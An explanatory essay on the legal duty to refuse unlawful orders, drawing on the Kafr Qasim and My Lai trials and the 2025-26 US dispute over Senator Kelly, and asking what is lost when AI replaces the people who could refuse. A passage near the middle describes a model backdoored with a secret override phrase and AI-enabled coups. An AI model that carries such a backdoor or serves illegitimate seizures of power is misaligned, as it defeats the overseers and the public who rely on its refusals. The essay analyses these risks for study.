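# The duty to refuse unlawful orders, and what remains of it when AI replaces the people who could refuse

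## The duty to refuse, and when it checks power

The military law of the United States and many other countries requires soldiers to refuse an order to commit an obvious crime. This is one of several rules about what subordinates should do when a superior gives an unlawful order. Lawyers mostly encounter these rules afterward, when a court must decide whom to punish for a massacre. The rules also matter for politics, because no ruler can personally arrest a parliament or clear a city square of protesters. Rulers need the cooperation of other people, often thousands of them, and some may refuse an illegitimate order. AI systems that do the same work could make much of that cooperation unnecessary.

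### Duty, permission and lost defense

People use the phrase "duty to refuse" for several different legal positions. Under a duty, obeying the order is itself a breach of the law. Under a permission, the subordinate may refuse and the superior may not retaliate, but a subordinate who obeys has not broken that rule. In other cases the law only removes a defense, so a subordinate who commits a crime by obeying cannot plead in court that a superior ordered it. This plea, called the superior orders defense, fails when the order was manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would recognize its illegality at once, without legal advice. Courts applied this test in the trials over the Kafr Qasim and My Lai massacres.

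Soldiers have a narrow duty to refuse unlawful orders. Under the American version, which the legal adviser Ellen Nohle describes in *Reforming Military Obedience*, soldiers need to comply only with lawful orders and must disobey manifestly unlawful ones. Courts presume that an order is lawful and have not accepted disobedience as a way to challenge it unless it is clearly unlawful. Soldiers may consider chiefly the rules that protect human dignity, not all the law that binds their government. They can refuse to shoot a prisoner, but cannot refuse to deploy on the ground that the war is one of aggression or that the constitution required a collective decision first. Nohle objects that the law holds soldiers responsible for doing wrong without giving them a matching right to avoid it. She would let them refuse any order that they honestly and reasonably believe exceeds the order-giver's legal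 powers. Currently, a soldier who refuses an order of doubtful legality risks a court later ruling that the order was lawful.

American civil servants are permitted to refuse unlawful orders. Under an older policy, which a 2017 report of the U.S. House of Representatives describes as "obey first, grieve later", federal employees were to carry out an order and complain afterwards. Congress rejected that policy in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which forbade agencies to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking the law. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Follow the Rules Act* (2017) recounts the case of Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who oversaw a contract. By his account, his supervisor ordered him to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. He refused because he thought that federal procurement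 regulations forbade the interference, and he lost his duties. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against him because the Act protected only refusals of orders contrary to a statute, and the order he refused was at most contrary to a regulation. A year later Congress extended the protection to refusals of orders that would violate any "law, rule, or regulation".

Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, say that civil servants may refuse and "arguably must", since they swear an oath to discharge their office faithfully. The qualifier "arguably" matters, because the provision itself restrains agencies that retaliate but does not penalize employees who obey. Employees who refuse also risk being wrong, since a body such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, decides afterwards whether the order was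 illegal. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote that employees who reasonably believe an order to be illegal deserve protection too, but the clause that Congress amended refers to orders that "would require" a violation and does not mention reasonable belief.

Contractors, meaning here employees of private companies that work for the state, have less protection. The right to disobey covers federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. The Senate report mentions contractors only in a footnote, which lists a separate 2016 law on whistleblower protection for the staff of contractors and grantees. Whistleblowing means reporting a wrong, not refusing to commit one. A contractor can quit, and remains answerable for any crime committed on an employer's instructions.

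An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, is in none of these positions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the law places duties on persons, and that to say today that an AI should follow the law is a bit like saying that cows or rocks should. (This is Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer; Sean O'Keefe co-wrote the article on civil servants.) An agent has no career for a statute to protect and no liberty for a court to take away. The people who build or use it can still be liable. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan note that when the user is the government, a range of immunity doctrines shields the state and its officials even from claims over lawless acts.

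### Four conditions

A right to refuse does not stop a command by itself. A refusal can obstruct a command only if carrying it out requires a person who knows enough to see the wrong, can bear to refuse, and is hard to replace. For example, an interior minister who wants a list of the government's opponents may need a clerk to compile it.

The minister has to ask the clerk for the names because they are on paper petitions in the basement, and only she has the key. If someone had scanned the petitions into a database that he could search from his own desk, he wouldn't have to ask anyone, and the clerk's courage would make no difference.

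Suppose that he does ask, but gives her two files and tells her to match the names in one with the addresses in the other. She assumes it is for a mailing. Another office picked the names and a third will use the result, and nobody in the chain has done anything that looks wrong to them. Governments deliberately divide secret work this way, a practice called compartmentalization, so that each person learns only what their task requires. Not knowing the law can have the same effect as not knowing the facts. Gotbaum and O'Keefe think most federal employees have never heard of the statute that protects them.

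In another version, the file is headed "opponents" and the clerk understands what that means. But she lives in ministry housing, and a colleague who refused last month lost his job and his flat within a week, so she types the list. Something like this happened at the US Social Security Administration in 2025, according to Gotbaum and O'Keefe. A court had barred DOGE, the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, from the agency's records, but many employees kept giving it access because they feared dismissal. A court order is about as clear a warning as an official can get, so ignorance doesn't explain why they complied.

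The law can encourage subordinates to refuse unlawful orders by protecting them from retaliation and by denying them the superior orders defense if they obey. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan quote, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check" on executive officials. He was discussing a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a rival. The team could be prosecuted even if the president were immune.

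Finally, suppose the clerk knows everything, fears nothing and refuses. The minister takes the file to another clerk and has his list by lunch. She loses her job, and he is delayed by about three hours. Her refusal would have hindered him much more if only she could read the old index, or if he expected every other clerk in the building to refuse too. Resignation has the same weakness. In January 2026 Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, quit over an instruction to stop investigating the immigration agent who had killed Renée Good. An order to stop work is especially hard to block by resigning, because the work stops when the investigator leaves.

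All four conditions come in degrees, and someone who meets them may still choose to obey. They also work partly by making leaders expect refusal. Gotbaum and O'Keefe suggest that leaders might hesitate to give an illegal order if more of their staff knew they could refuse it. If so, a count of known refusals understates the check on leaders' power, because it leaves out the orders they decided not to give.

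### What it means to replace people

AI can take over the clerk's work to different extents. At the mild end, it advises the clerk, who asks a model which petitioners look politically active, reads the answer and writes the list herself. The minister still needs her, and she still sees what she is making, but part of what she knows now comes from the model. Kenneth Payne of King's College London worries about this use of AI in military decisions. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* describes an experiment of his in which AI chose to use tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios he had designed. Payne says that no country is considering letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but he worries about the commander who reads such a system's advice. We cannot infer from one researcher's scenarios what an army's own software would recommend. A clerk with a good AI assistant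 may also do the work of several, so the minister needs to ask fewer people.

With more automation, AI proposes and a person approves. The clerk opens her screen to a finished list of forty thousand names and a button. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan sketch the same arrangement for criminal justice: AI investigators apply for a warrant and collect the evidence, AI prosecutors draft the complaint, and human lawyers approve the papers and submit them to the court. Those lawyers can still refuse, with the same legal protection as before, but they no longer see how the case was put together. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Salon that before the point of decision, a system makes determinations that the human "may or may not be aware of". One approver is also easier to replace than an office of investigators.

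Military writers separate a human "in the loop", who takes an active part in the decision, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Payne says the debate has retreated over the years from demanding people in the loop to demanding people on it. This is a large retreat for refusal, because a clerk can stop the list by doing nothing only if the system waits for her approval. If it runs unless she intervenes, the list goes through whenever she fails to act, including when she is timid or distracted.

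At the far end, AI acts alone. The minister types a request and gets the list, and the only person directly involved who could refuse is the minister, who wants it. Engineers, suppliers and data-center technicians can still withhold their work, but most of them make that choice long before the request, without knowing what it will be. On paper, American weapons policy does not go this far. Daniels describes it as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the deployment of autonomous weapon systems". But deployment may be a single decision to release a swarm that then selects many targets.

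### The worry, and the case against it

In an interview that Reason (2026) dates to mid-February 2026, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei what would keep AI from becoming a tool of authoritarian takeover inside a democracy. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the example of an autonomous drone swarm. As quoted by Salon, he said the constitutional protections in military structures rest on there being "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". He added that those protections may be missing if the weapons are fully autonomous. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes power and uses AI for work that once needed many supporters.

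Amodei extended the thought to surveillance, saying that AI could transcribe what people say in public, work out who belongs to the opposition and "make a map of all 100 million". "Replace" is slightly misleading here, because no ministry ever had enough clerks for that job. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) notes that in 2013 and earlier the American government collected far more private communication than its staff could process, so most people escaped notice. A shortage of labor, rather than anyone's conscience, protected them, and AI removes that shortage without adding anyone who might object.

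Amodei had an interest in the matter, since his company was then in dispute with the Defense Department over limits on the military use of Claude. He does not oppose autonomous weapons as such. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* quotes an essay, evidently the long one that Fortune (2026) reported on in January, in which he grants them "legitimate uses in defending democracy". The Nonzero article attributes his caution to doubts about their reliability. His remark to Douthat does not depend on those doubts, because a drone that never mistook its target would still carry out an illegal order, and would do so more effectively.

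The Pentagon answered that it obeys the law. According to Nonzero, one official said that the department's regulations already keep human judgment in the chain of decisions leading to a strike. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the department would never conduct unconstitutional mass surveillance because such surveillance is illegal. Reason replied that illegality has not always stopped governments. That seems right, and the duty to refuse unlawful orders matters only when superiors give them.

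A more serious objection is to the words "we hope", since humans often obey. Nohle cites research in which ordinary people err toward obedience even where no law requires it, and the Social Security staff went along despite a court order. If the human check is this weak, a machine built to refuse might do better. Some developers already try to build one. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. They write that Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic wants the model to be open about declining, as a "transparent conscientious objector". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, which quotes the passage about soldiers, observes that we normally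 reserve this language for people whose conscience we think deserves respect. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would go further and require AI agents in high-stakes government use to be law-following, meaning that they refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them.

Christof Heyns, when he was the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, doubted that autonomous weapons could tell a legal order from an illegal one, as Nohle recalls. That doubt is somewhat weaker now that language models can read statutes, though Payne still considers current systems poor at legal and moral judgment.

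On two of the four conditions, a refusing model does better than the clerk, because the request has to pass through it every time and it has no flat to lose. If the minister splits the job into harmless pieces, its knowledge is no better than hers. It may also be much easier to replace. A minister who wants fifty clerks to comply must persuade or dismiss them one at a time, whereas retraining can remove the refusal from every copy of a model, and a rival's model may never have had it. Even a model that seems to refuse reliably may have a backdoor, such as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's example of a secret phrase that lets a user override its legal constraints. Such a model could pass an ordinary test and still obey whoever knew the phrase.

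## The Kafr Qasim and My Lai trials: when an order is manifestly unlawful

### The curfew of 29 October 1956

On the day the Sinai war began, the Israeli army brought forward the nightly curfew in several Arab villages near the Jordanian border. The villagers were Israeli citizens living under military rule. In Kafr Qasim, a village of just under 2,000 people, the curfew usually began at 10 p.m. (some accounts give 9 p.m.). That day it began at 5 p.m., and the village had half an hour's notice, according to Akevot, an Israeli institute that publishes archival documents on the case. Laborers still at work outside the village did not hear of the change.

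Colonel Issachar Shadmi commanded the brigade responsible for the area, and Major Shmuel Malinki commanded the Border Police battalion assigned to enforce the curfew. Malinki testified that he asked Shadmi what to do about a civilian who came home unaware of the curfew. *Kufr Qassem*, by the legal scholar Leora Bilsky, quotes the reply as Malinki remembered it. Shadmi said he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them". Shadmi denied this. A commission of inquiry appointed by the prime minister believed him and declined to explain why. The military court that later tried Malinki disagreed with the commission about Shadmi and called his order "manifestly illegal".

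Malinki briefed his officers that afternoon, including Nimrod Lampert, a 22-year-old lieutenant posted to the village of Kafr Bara. In an interview half a century later, Lampert recalled that Malinki had considered a few deaths in every village "desirable" (CounterPunch, 2008). Lampert did not carry out the order, which, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, he described as a directive to "murder people in cold blood".

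In Kafr Qasim, Lieutenant Gavriel Dahan's platoon did carry out the order. From 5 p.m. until nearly 6 p.m., his men stopped villagers returning in trucks and on a horse-drawn wagon, and shot 47 of them, including women and children. One villager, who could see the bodies of an earlier group, asked Dahan why he wanted to shoot them. Dahan told him to shut up and gave the order to fire. The policemen claimed in their statements that the victims had run, but the court rejected this claim as a lie.

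A boy and a man also died in two nearby villages. But most of the officers under the same order let people go home. The activist Uri Avnery recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that they "simply did not follow the command". One officer, Yehuda Frankental, refused on his own initiative, while a company commander, Haim Levy, let his platoon leaders decide.

These officers were in a much stronger position than the clerk with the list of petitioners. Each commanded the men at the entrance to a village and could see that the people coming toward him were tired laborers. Shadmi had about an hour to notice that nobody was shooting and send someone else. To refuse, the officers only had to let the trucks through, without confronting Shadmi or persuading anyone.

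Dahan could have done the same, and the court cited the other officers' restraint when it rejected his claim that he had no choice. It is harder to say why he fired. Bilsky points to the years the Border Police had spent fighting "infiltrators", people who crossed the border illegally, many of them refugees trying to return. Soldiers testified that they found it hard to tell an infiltrator from an Arab citizen. When asked about the murdered women, Malinki replied that nobody could guarantee that a woman with a belly was pregnant and not a fighter carrying something. This may partly explain what Dahan's platoon did, but Lampert had served in the same battalion and heard the same briefing.

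### The black flag

In October 1958, after about a hundred sessions, the court convicted eight of the eleven Border Police men on trial and acquitted the other three. Israeli law, following British law, already required a soldier to disregard a manifestly unlawful order. Judge Binyamin Halevi's judgment became famous for explaining how a soldier should recognize one. He wrote that the illegality "must wave like a black flag over the given order" and must be the sort that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart". He expressly excluded illegality that is formal, obscure or apparent only to legal scholars. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013), a history of the trial, argues that the lawyers and defendants shaped this doctrine along with the judges.

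Shadmi's instructions illustrate his distinction because they were illegal in two ways. Only the Military Governor could impose a curfew under the emergency regulations, and Shadmi had changed the hours by word of mouth without him. The curfew was therefore unlawful, but a policeman at a roadblock could hardly be expected to know that. If he had merely sent latecomers home, he would have been enforcing an illegal curfew with no black flag over it. But he could see that shooting them was wrong without knowing who had the authority to impose a curfew.

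Halevi added that the illegality is plain if the eye "is not blind" and the heart "is not impenetrable or corrupt", so the test assumes a soldier with ordinary moral perception. Bilsky notes that where the soldiers spoke of "Arabs", Halevi wrote "citizens". A soldier who has learned to see every returning laborer as a possible infiltrator may feel no revulsion. A court can and should still convict him, but the test is then a standard for punishing people afterwards and a poor guide to who will refuse when the order is given.

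The punishments were milder than the language of the judgment. Malinki received 17 years, Dahan 15, and the others between seven and 15. According to Time's *Israel Day of Atonement*, Halevi did not impose life imprisonment mainly because none of the eight had initiated the order. The court thus rejected superior orders as a defense but still gave shorter sentences because of them. In 1959 an appeal court reduced Malinki's term to 14 years, those of Dahan and a squad commander to ten, and the rest to three. Pardons and remissions freed all of them by November 1959. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Military Tribunal Sentences Eight Policemen for Killing Arabs* noted that they had also spent almost two years in custody before sentencing. According to Bilsky, the defense establishment promoted them after their release.

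Shadmi was tried separately. The court acquitted him of the murder charges and fined him ten Israeli cents for bringing the curfew forward without the governor's written authorization. The colonel was punished only for a formal illegality, the kind Halevi had said soldiers need not look for. Jack Goldsmith calls subordinates' fear of prosecution a "very powerful check", but it depends on what they expect a court to do and how long they expect the sentence to last. An officer who had followed the Kafr Qasim case to its end could reasonably have concluded that obeying an unlawful order carried little legal risk.

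### Calley's defense

American courts faced the same questions after the My Lai massacre. On 16 March 1968, soldiers of C Company entered My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam, expecting an experienced enemy battalion. They met no hostile fire, and First Lieutenant William Calley's platoon found only unarmed villagers. In *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?* (2017), former military prosecutor John Ford puts the number of dead between 350 and 500.

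What the soldiers had been told is still in dispute. Captain Ernest Medina, the company commander, had briefed them the day before. Calley testified that Medina told them to kill every living thing, and that during the operation Medina twice radioed to ask about the delay and told him to "waste" the villagers he had detained. Medina testified that he had ordered the men to burn the houses, kill the livestock and close the wells. He said that when someone asked whether they should also kill women and children, he answered no and told them to use common sense. Judge Quinn (1973) records in *United States v William L. Calley, Jr* that other witnesses gave some support to both versions. Medina had reason to deny the order, since he faced charges over the same events.

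Calley told Private Paul Meadlo, who was guarding 30 to 40 villagers, "You know what to do", and walked off. When he came back and found them alive, he said he wanted them dead, and the two men shot them. They also shot a larger group at an irrigation ditch, which Meadlo estimated at 75 to 100 people. Private James Dursi refused Calley's order to join in, and Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun. Neither refusal saved the people in the ditch, because Calley had a rifle and fired 10 to 15 magazines himself, whereas at Kafr Bara the officer in command refused.

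Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air, landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. He then had the villagers flown out and reported the killings. Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, so he was not refusing an order. He was also outside Calley's platoon, had armed men with him, and could see much more of the hamlet than Dursi could. JURIST's *The My Lai Massacre Trial Archives* (2000) credits him and Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran, with bringing the massacre to light after a cover-up.

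At Calley's court-martial in 1971, the judge gave the panel, the military equivalent of a jury, an instruction that later courts and manuals have followed closely. He ruled that any order to kill unresisting people in American custody was illegal as a matter of law. The panel then had to decide whether Calley had acted on such an order and, if so, whether he actually knew it was unlawful. On the question of his knowledge, they could weigh his rank, schooling, training and experience. If he did not know, they had to decide whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known in the same circumstances. The order would excuse Calley only if he did not know it was unlawful and such a man would not have known either. The judge acknowledged that armies depend on obedience, but said that a soldier is "a reasoning agent" who must respond as a person and not as a machine.

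The panel convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people and of assaulting a small child with intent to murder. It sentenced him to life imprisonment, and within five months the commanding general at Fort Benning cut the sentence to 20 years (*Calley v. Callaway*, Fifth Circuit, 1975). In a Gallup poll, 79% of respondents disapproved of the verdict and 9% approved. Some Israelis had likewise written to their leaders after the Kafr Qasim killings to say that men who followed orders should not be tried.

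On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that his orders were not palpably illegal and that he honestly believed everyone in the village to be the enemy. Quinn replied that this would not have helped him even if true, because killing an enemy who has surrendered is murder. Calley had also admitted knowing that the normal practice was to question villagers, release those who could account for themselves, and evacuate the rest.

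Quinn also noted that the panel returned a general verdict, without reasons, which people who cite the case tend to leave out. The panel may have decided that Medina never gave the order, in which case the verdict in the best-known American trial about superior orders did not depend on the test for them.

Two judges on the appeal court in *United States v. Calley* disagreed about whether the test was fair. Chief Judge Darden dissented because he thought it too strict for combat. It allowed serious punishment of men whose training had made them eager to comply, and conviction of men who lacked ordinary sense and understanding. Judge Duncan, concurring, answered that the officials who wrote the rule and the president who approved it were well aware of how much armies need obedience. Darden's objection has some merit, since an army that drills recruits in instant obedience shares some responsibility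 for the result, but it is weak on Calley's facts. The court said, in a passage Ford quotes, that the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known the killings were illegal.

Calley got out on parole after serving a fraction of his term.

### The rules in force

American military law has no article that simply commands soldiers to disobey unlawful orders. The duty follows from several rules taken together.

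Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes anyone in the armed forces who willfully disobeys a *lawful* command of a superior commissioned officer. Article 92 punishes failure to obey a *lawful* general order or regulation, or any other lawful order that the person knows of and has a duty to obey. Because both articles require the order to be lawful, refusing an unlawful order is not an offense under either.

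Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), acting under orders is a defense to a criminal charge unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. This is nearly the same as the Calley instruction. Either condition defeats the defense, so a military lawyer who recognizes a subtle illegality and obeys anyway cannot argue that an ordinary soldier would have missed it.

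*The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders* (Colangelo 2018) explains why losing the defense of superior orders creates a duty to disobey. Someone who carries out an order to murder or torture is liable for that crime, so the only way to stay within the law is to refuse. The court punishes the crime, not the obedience, so an order can be unlawful without creating this duty. If a colonel orders a private to repaint the colonel's holiday house, the private may be entitled to refuse, but he commits no crime by painting it. When a group of American lawmakers told troops in a 2025 video that they can refuse illegal orders, they were restating a rule that is decades old.

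International law has been both stricter and more lenient on the defense of superior orders. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, under which the Allies tried the Nazi leadership, abolished the defense, though a superior's order could still reduce the sentence. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, partly restored it. An order from a government or a superior, military or civilian, excuses the accused only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defense is never available for those crimes. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty.

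### A clear order and a doubtful one

Ford describes a case from Iraq in 2008 in which the test was easy to apply. American soldiers had captured four men in a house containing weapons. Their first sergeant had the prisoners taken to a canal and told his men to shoot them in revenge for dead comrades. Some soldiers refused and others took part.

The order to fire was unlawful because the law forbids killing prisoners. A soldier who knew that and fired has no defense. If he claims he didn't know, the court asks what a person of ordinary sense would have understood at that canal. The prisoners were in custody and posed no threat, and the sergeant had said the motive was revenge. No fact unknown to him could have made the killing lawful, so the defense fails. None of the men who were tried attempted this defense. A soldier who refused committed no offense under Article 90 or 92, because the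 order was not lawful.

Suppose that an officer orders a gunner to destroy a house that holds an enemy weapons store, and a family lives next door. The law of war permits an attack that endangers civilians if the military value of the target outweighs the expected harm to them. The gunner thinks it doesn't, but whether the order is unlawful depends on what is in the store, how soon the enemy will use it and who is at home, and the officer probably knows more about all of this than he does. The gunner suspects that the order is unlawful but doesn't know it. An ordinary person in his place couldn't be sure either, especially if the casualty estimate came from an AI system whose workings he couldn't examine.

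So the order is not manifestly unlawful. Colangelo quotes the legal scholar Mark Osiel for the general rule that an order is not manifestly illegal if a soldier has to exercise "situational judgment" to discover that it is illegal. The gunner has a defense if he fires, even if a court later finds that the strike was disproportionate, but he can be convicted of disobedience if he refuses and the court finds that the officer's judgment was reasonable.

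Training can make an order's illegality clear to a soldier who would otherwise have been unsure. At Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, guards abused detainees in ways that no memo had authorized and that anyone would have recognized as criminal. But the American commander in Iraq, Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, had also approved the use of dogs, sleep deprivation and extreme temperatures in a memo, and the Army's interrogation manual permitted none of these. A cook might not have known that, but Ford argues that soldiers assigned to detainees had no such excuse. They would have had to plead that they had never learned the rules of their own job, which is itself dereliction of duty. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse. Sanchez faced no disciplinary action for his memo, which Ford considers an illegal order.

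Colangelo tries to extend the test to nuclear weapons. He argues that an order to use them near a civilian population may be manifestly illegal if conventional weapons could achieve much the same military objective there. This fits poorly with Osiel's rule, because someone has to judge whether conventional weapons would do, which looks like demanding situational judgment. Colangelo answers that liability depends on a person's place in the chain of command, and that only people with enough information to refuse can be liable. That may work for the senior officers who vet a strike, but it would do little for the crew that launches the missile.

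### Refusing at one's own risk

Courts presume that military orders are lawful. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley*, written after the verdict, said that a soldier who refuses an order is considered guilty until he proves at his court-martial that the order was illegal, and that he rarely succeeds. The article added that soldiers who defied orders in battle had sometimes been shot on the spot, though military law does not authorize this.

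The presumption that an order is lawful is hardest to overcome when the objection is to a whole operation. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping deployment to Macedonia. He argued that both the uniform order and the deployment were illegal. A court-martial convicted him and gave him a bad-conduct discharge. In *United States v. New* (2001) the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction. It ruled that the judge, not the panel, decides whether an order is lawful, and that the legality of the deployment was a political question that courts do not decide. A civilian appeals court rejected his challenge in 2006, and Nohle cites that decision for the rule against testing a doubtful order by disobeying it.

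Later objectors had no more success. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal. The judge did not let him present that defense, and the Army eventually discharged him under other than honorable conditions. Captain Nathan Michael Smith's approach seems more disciplined. He obeyed orders to deploy to Kuwait in 2016 for the campaign against the Islamic State, and meanwhile sued over its legality. A federal judge dismissed the suit because decisions about war belong to the president and Congress. Neither officer got a ruling on whether his war was legal.

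### Whether to widen the right

The wider right to refuse that Nohle proposes would cover objections like New's and Watada's, and courts would have to rule on them. One of her examples is President Trump's threats to take over Greenland. Under the decisions in New's and Watada's cases, it seems that American soldiers could be bound to invade an ally that poses no threat. They would have to refuse to shoot captured Danish soldiers, but would have no recognized right to refuse to deploy.

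The usual reply is that armies could not function this way. Even Colangelo, who argues for a duty to refuse some nuclear orders, thinks the "entire structure of military command" would crumble if subordinates second-guessed every order of debatable legality. Another objection is that voters choose the government that decides on war, so soldiers who can decline a war have a veto that nobody elected them to hold. They might use it well by refusing to fight over Greenland, but officers with the same right could also refuse to withdraw from a war they wanted to continue, if they persuaded themselves that the president had no power to end it.

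Nohle answers that military effectiveness is valuable only when the military action is lawful, and that an efficient war of aggression is worse than an inefficient one. On civilian control, she points out that soldiers owe obedience to their commanders, not directly to the civilian government. Civilians also made the laws that limit war, so soldiers who enforced those limits would be upholding civilian control. She also doubts that armies would fall apart, citing research that found soldiers fight mostly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and much less because the law compels them.

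The argument about civilian control seems right where the law is clear, as it would be for an unprovoked invasion of an ally. It is much less convincing where the law is contested, as the law on American war powers usually is. Ford notes that President Obama began a major military action in Libya in 2011 without seeking approval from Congress, and that such cases leave both sides with plausible arguments. Nohle requires only that a soldier's belief that an order is illegal be honest and reasonable. In such cases it often will be, so her rule would cover refusals to take part in many military actions ordered by recent presidents. Under the present rule, the same uncertainty entirely favors the commander.

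If people obey too readily even when no law requires it, as her evidence suggests, a wider right to refuse would do little harm to discipline, but it would also add little to the check on presidents because few soldiers would use it. It might matter most among senior officers, who have lawyers at hand, know what an operation is for and are harder to replace than a medic. Even they would need judges willing to hear the case. If courts kept treating deployments as political questions, an officer who refused one would still be court-martialed, as Michael New was, despite the new right.

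## The American dispute of 2025-26 over telling troops they can refuse

### Lawyers, boats and a video

A commander who is unsure about an order can ask a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer who advises on military law. On 21 February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top judge advocates of the Army and the Air Force and asked for nominees to replace them and to fill the same post in the Navy. He said afterward that he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Presidents may choose their senior officers, and an overcautious lawyer can hold up a lawful operation. Commanders can recognize a plainly criminal order, such as one to shoot prisoners, without a lawyer. They need legal advice on the doubtful orders that the manifest-illegality test leaves open, and the dismissals give judge advocates a reason to resolve those doubts in the president's favor. It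 is hard to know whether many have done so, because their advice is confidential.

In June 2025 President Trump began sending National Guard troops into American cities, including Los Angeles, Washington and Chicago. In September the military began lethal strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. Articles of impeachment filed against Hegseth in 2026 put the death toll at 243, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*. The House voted narrowly on 10 November 2026 to send the articles to a committee, effectively ending the impeachment effort. Hegseth calls the operations lawful.

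The administration maintained that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The men on the boats might be lawful targets if that was true, but otherwise the military was killing criminal suspects it should have arrested. An aircrew can hardly determine whether such a conflict exists, and their superiors had already told them it did. A reported incident on 2 September looks much clearer. According to press accounts, a second strike killed survivors clinging to the wreckage of their boat. The Defense Department's own Law of War Manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

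On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress with military or national security backgrounds released a video telling serving troops and intelligence officers that they "can" and "must refuse illegal orders", as quoted in States Newsroom's *Limits on speech rights for military retirees at issue* (2026). They accused the administration of pitting the military against American citizens but did not name a specific order to refuse. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona came closest to doing so 12 days later on CNN, when he was asked whether a second strike to eliminate survivors would be a war crime. He said "it seems to" and that he would have refused to carry it out.

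The lawmakers also said, "No one has to carry out orders that violate the law or our Constitution." This is true but leaves out the risk of refusing. Michael New, the medic who refused to wear United Nations insignia for the Macedonia mission, believed that the order and the mission were illegal. He received a bad-conduct discharge, and no court decided whether he was right about the mission. A soldier who took the lawmakers' statement at face value could make the same mistake. The lawmakers could hardly explain in a short video which illegal orders a soldier can safely refuse, though a soldier would need that information most.

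### The punishment of Mark Kelly

Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" Federal prosecutors in Washington then tried to charge all six lawmakers. According to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay* (2026), they hoped to use a law against counseling "insubordination, disloyalty, mutiny" and similar offenses among troops. On 10 February 2026 a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence for a serious federal charge, refused to approve the charges.

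The grand jurors were in a better position to refuse than most soldiers are. The prosecutors had to show them the evidence, no superior could dismiss them for voting no, and the prosecutors could not legally indict without them. Prosecutors may take a rejected case to another grand jury, but they must then persuade at least 12 more citizens.

The Defense Department could punish Kelly without a grand jury because he is a retired Navy captain who draws a military pension. The Uniform Code of Military Justice applies to retired officers with pensions, and the Navy can recall them to active duty. In late November the department raised the possibility of recalling Kelly for a court-martial. The other five do not draw military pensions, which CBS News gives as the reason the department took no action against them.

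On 5 January 2026 Hegseth took a milder step, sending Kelly a letter of censure for conduct unbecoming an officer and conduct prejudicial to good order and discipline, which are offenses under Articles 133 and 134 of the code. He wrote that Kelly had called lawful operations illegal and had counseled troops to refuse orders related to them. He also told the Navy to consider lowering Kelly's retired rank, and with it his pension, and warned Kelly that further such statements could lead to prosecution. Kelly could write a rebuttal to the letter but could not appeal it. Hegseth would have the final say in the proceeding over Kelly's rank.

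Kelly sued a week later. On 12 February, two days after the grand jury's refusal, Judge Richard Leon granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped the department from reducing Kelly's rank or pay while the lawsuit continues. The government gave notice of appeal on 24 February, and three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 7 May. They had apparently not ruled by mid-November, when the Arizona Daily Star described the appeal as ongoing. The injunction reflects Leon's view that Kelly will probably win, but no court has yet given a final judgment on his claims.

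### What the two sides argue

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Leon applied the ordinary test for retaliation against speech. Kelly had to show that the First Amendment protected what he said, that the government did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from saying it again, and that it acted because of his speech. The threat to his rank and pension met the second requirement. The third was easy to show because Hegseth's letter gave Kelly's public statements as the reason for the censure. Kelly's claim therefore depended almost entirely on whether the First Amendment protected his speech.

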